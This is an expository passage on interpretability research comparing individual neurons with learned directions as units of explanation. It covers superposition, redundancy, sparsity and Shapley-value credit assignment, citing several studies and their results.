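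The researchers made more progress with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Of 257 units with large estimated effects, the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name capitals of other states, as we would expect if those units identify the state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing just one unit in the cluster for naming a capital made the model name the state instead.

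These tests are better evidence of a mechanism than a drop in accuracy is, because each predicts a particular wrong answer. However, changing the cluster for the general idea of a state didn't alter the top answer. The researchers could also choose a different factor for each cluster, and they left most of the 257 units out of their explanation.

### Whether units are the right parts

Whether a unit has a backup is a separate question from whether we can describe what it does, though redundancy is sometimes a reason to doubt that units are worth studying. Two units that both detect snow can replace each other, and both are easy to describe. Suppose instead that a and b measure how much snow and how many trees are in a picture, and that two units have activations a + b and a − b. Neither unit can replace the other, since recovering a or b takes both, but each is harder to describe because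 it mixes snow with trees.

Redundancy gives one reason to prefer directions that combine units over single units. If 20 units carry the same signal with different noise, their average is a single direction that describes the signal more briefly and accurately than any one unit does. But directions can be redundant too, as Jiang's probes often found the same information in other directions after the first was removed.

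The main argument against explaining a network through individual units is that many units seem to respond to unrelated things. One famous unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two units can represent three features with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one feature is active, the dot product of the activations with each direction is 1 for that feature and about −0.5 for the other two. This works well as long as the features are rarely active together, but the first unit responds to all three.

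Articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpreting networks, report that superposition can arise during training when useful features are rarely active. They recommend dictionary learning, which often means training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent each set of activations using a few directions from a long list.

Units that mix concepts don't prove superposition, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the observation that units mix concepts from superposition, which is one possible explanation. For example, two units that encode a + b and a − b each mix the features a and b, but they don't have to represent any features beyond those two.

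Finding the right features might not be enough either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features have to share a limited number of channels between layers. This can create strong connections between features that never occur together, and these connections can be mistaken for functional ones.

Several experiments have compared individual units with other directions. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations in AlexNet's first fully connected layer took 42 principal components but 2,782 individual units. This comparison favors principal components because they are chosen to capture the most variation. In most layers, deleting the components with the most variation also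 did more damage than deleting the units with the most variation. This is better evidence, but each deleted component also removed more of the activity, so a fairer test would remove the same amount of variation in both cases. Principal components also cannot fully untangle superposition, because there are never more components than units.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people could recognize what activates a unit or a learned direction. Each of 481 participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. Participants who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

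| Experiment | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with similar objects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with similar objects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions were consistently clearer than the units, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. They also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the units did. But the units were also meaningful, and the method somewhat favored the directions. For each unit, the researchers learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most, then used the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. The task also tests only whether people can recognize a pattern in strongly activating images, which doesn't show that they can explain what the network does with it.

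Individual units still tend to match visual concepts better than arbitrary directions do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes randomly rotating the activations of an AlexNet layer, which preserves all the information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The larger the rotation, the fewer visual concepts matched a single direction. One likely reason is that the network applies its activation function to each unit separately, not to mixtures of units.

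Arora and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of language models underrated units because they often measured an MLP's outputs instead of the activations inside it. Each unit adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the output channels, so preserving one unit's contribution may require keeping thousands of channels. Groups of activations were about 100 times smaller than groups of outputs that worked equally well. With a better method of estimating effects, the activation groups were also as small as groups of sparse-autoencoder features. Using units also avoids the need for a second network, which those features require and which always leaves some of the original activity unexplained.

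Newer work at Goodfire gives broader support to explanations built on units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks many apparent mixtures are natural extensions of one idea. For example, one unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The 90% figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

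In more direct tests, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write a description of each unit. Using these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing text that activated the unit from random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the model predicted a unit's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the unit.

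These descriptions focus on strong activations. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its effect, and that weaker ones often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of a unit's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. Different cut-offs may explain part of the disagreement. In a text of a million tokens, those two ranges contain 60,000 activations, far more than the few examples that descriptions often rely on.

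Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A unit may therefore have several functions but perform them at different times, in which case the context can show which one applies. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they also found that units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

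Whether units or learned directions make a better basis for explanations may depend on the network and the purpose. People found learned directions easier to recognize than units in two older image networks, but in a newer language model, units isolated a grammatical behavior as well as learned features did. Redundancy alone is not a reason to prefer either, but it does mean researchers should test units in groups. Zhou and Bau's work on individual classes had already suggested this in response to the warning that selective units are misleading.

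### Whether sparser networks are easier to explain

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether removing unnecessary connections makes a network easier to understand. They counted the units that matched visible concepts in image classifiers as they pruned more and more weights. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, the count stayed about the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone, so pruning did little harm to this kind of interpretability but didn't improve it. The count covers only what units respond to, so it can't show whether having fewer connections made the network's calculations easier to follow.

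Training a network with few connections from the start has worked better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They isolated the groups of parts needed for simple tasks involving computer code, which were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Unlike a list of 200 units, one of these groups can be read as a step-by-step mechanism: one unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

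Sparser models, however, are less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An explanation of a sparse model may not apply to a dense one that learned the same task, just as an explanation of a winning ticket may not apply to the full network.

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another way, because they use only some of their units for each token. Arora and colleagues suggest that such designs may make units easier to interpret. But in two of these models, inneratom-ai found that units looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens among its experts. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the units look almost as selective. The results may differ for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, which inneratom-ai did not test.

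### What an explanation should include

When several units share a function, knowing which one is most important isn't enough to predict what will happen if it fails. A more useful explanation would include all the units in the group, how much each contributes, how many of them the network can lose, and which inputs the group handles.

Suppose units A, B and C add 3, 2 and 1 to a score, and the answer is right if the score exceeds 2.5:

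| Units removed | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | right |
| A | 3 | right |
| B | 4 | right |
| C | 5 | right |
| B and C | 3 | right |
| A and C | 2 | wrong |
| A and B | 1 | wrong |
| All three | 0 | wrong |

The group of units A, B and C still works after losing any one unit, or B and C together, but fails if it loses A along with either of the others. An explanation should therefore give both the number of units the group can lose regardless of which ones they are and the combinations whose loss causes failure.

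A contributes half of the score, but its contribution to the answer is larger. The three units can be removed one at a time in six orders. The answer becomes wrong when A is removed in four of these orders, when B is removed in one, and when C is removed in one. These fractions, 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, are the units' Shapley values, a measure of contribution from game theory.

Shapley values give credit to units that single-unit ablation misses, but they don't show how much redundancy there is. Two equally important units each get half the credit whether either one is enough to produce the effect, each contributes half of it, or both are needed. To find out how many units a group can lose, researchers have to remove them in combination.

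Describing the inputs on which a group of units matters takes two tests. One is to find those inputs and see what they have in common. The other is to choose inputs that fit the description and see how often the group matters. The "an" group did well on both, with some exceptions. One is the phrase "to give you an", after which removing the group has little effect, probably because the rest of the phrase is enough to suggest "example".

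The number of groups that researchers find is a poor guide to how many inputs those groups can explain. In a sample that a language model classified by function, groups for grammar made up 2.9% of the total but covered 15.3% of the prompts that the sample explained, while groups for particular topics made up 9.0% and covered 3.0%.
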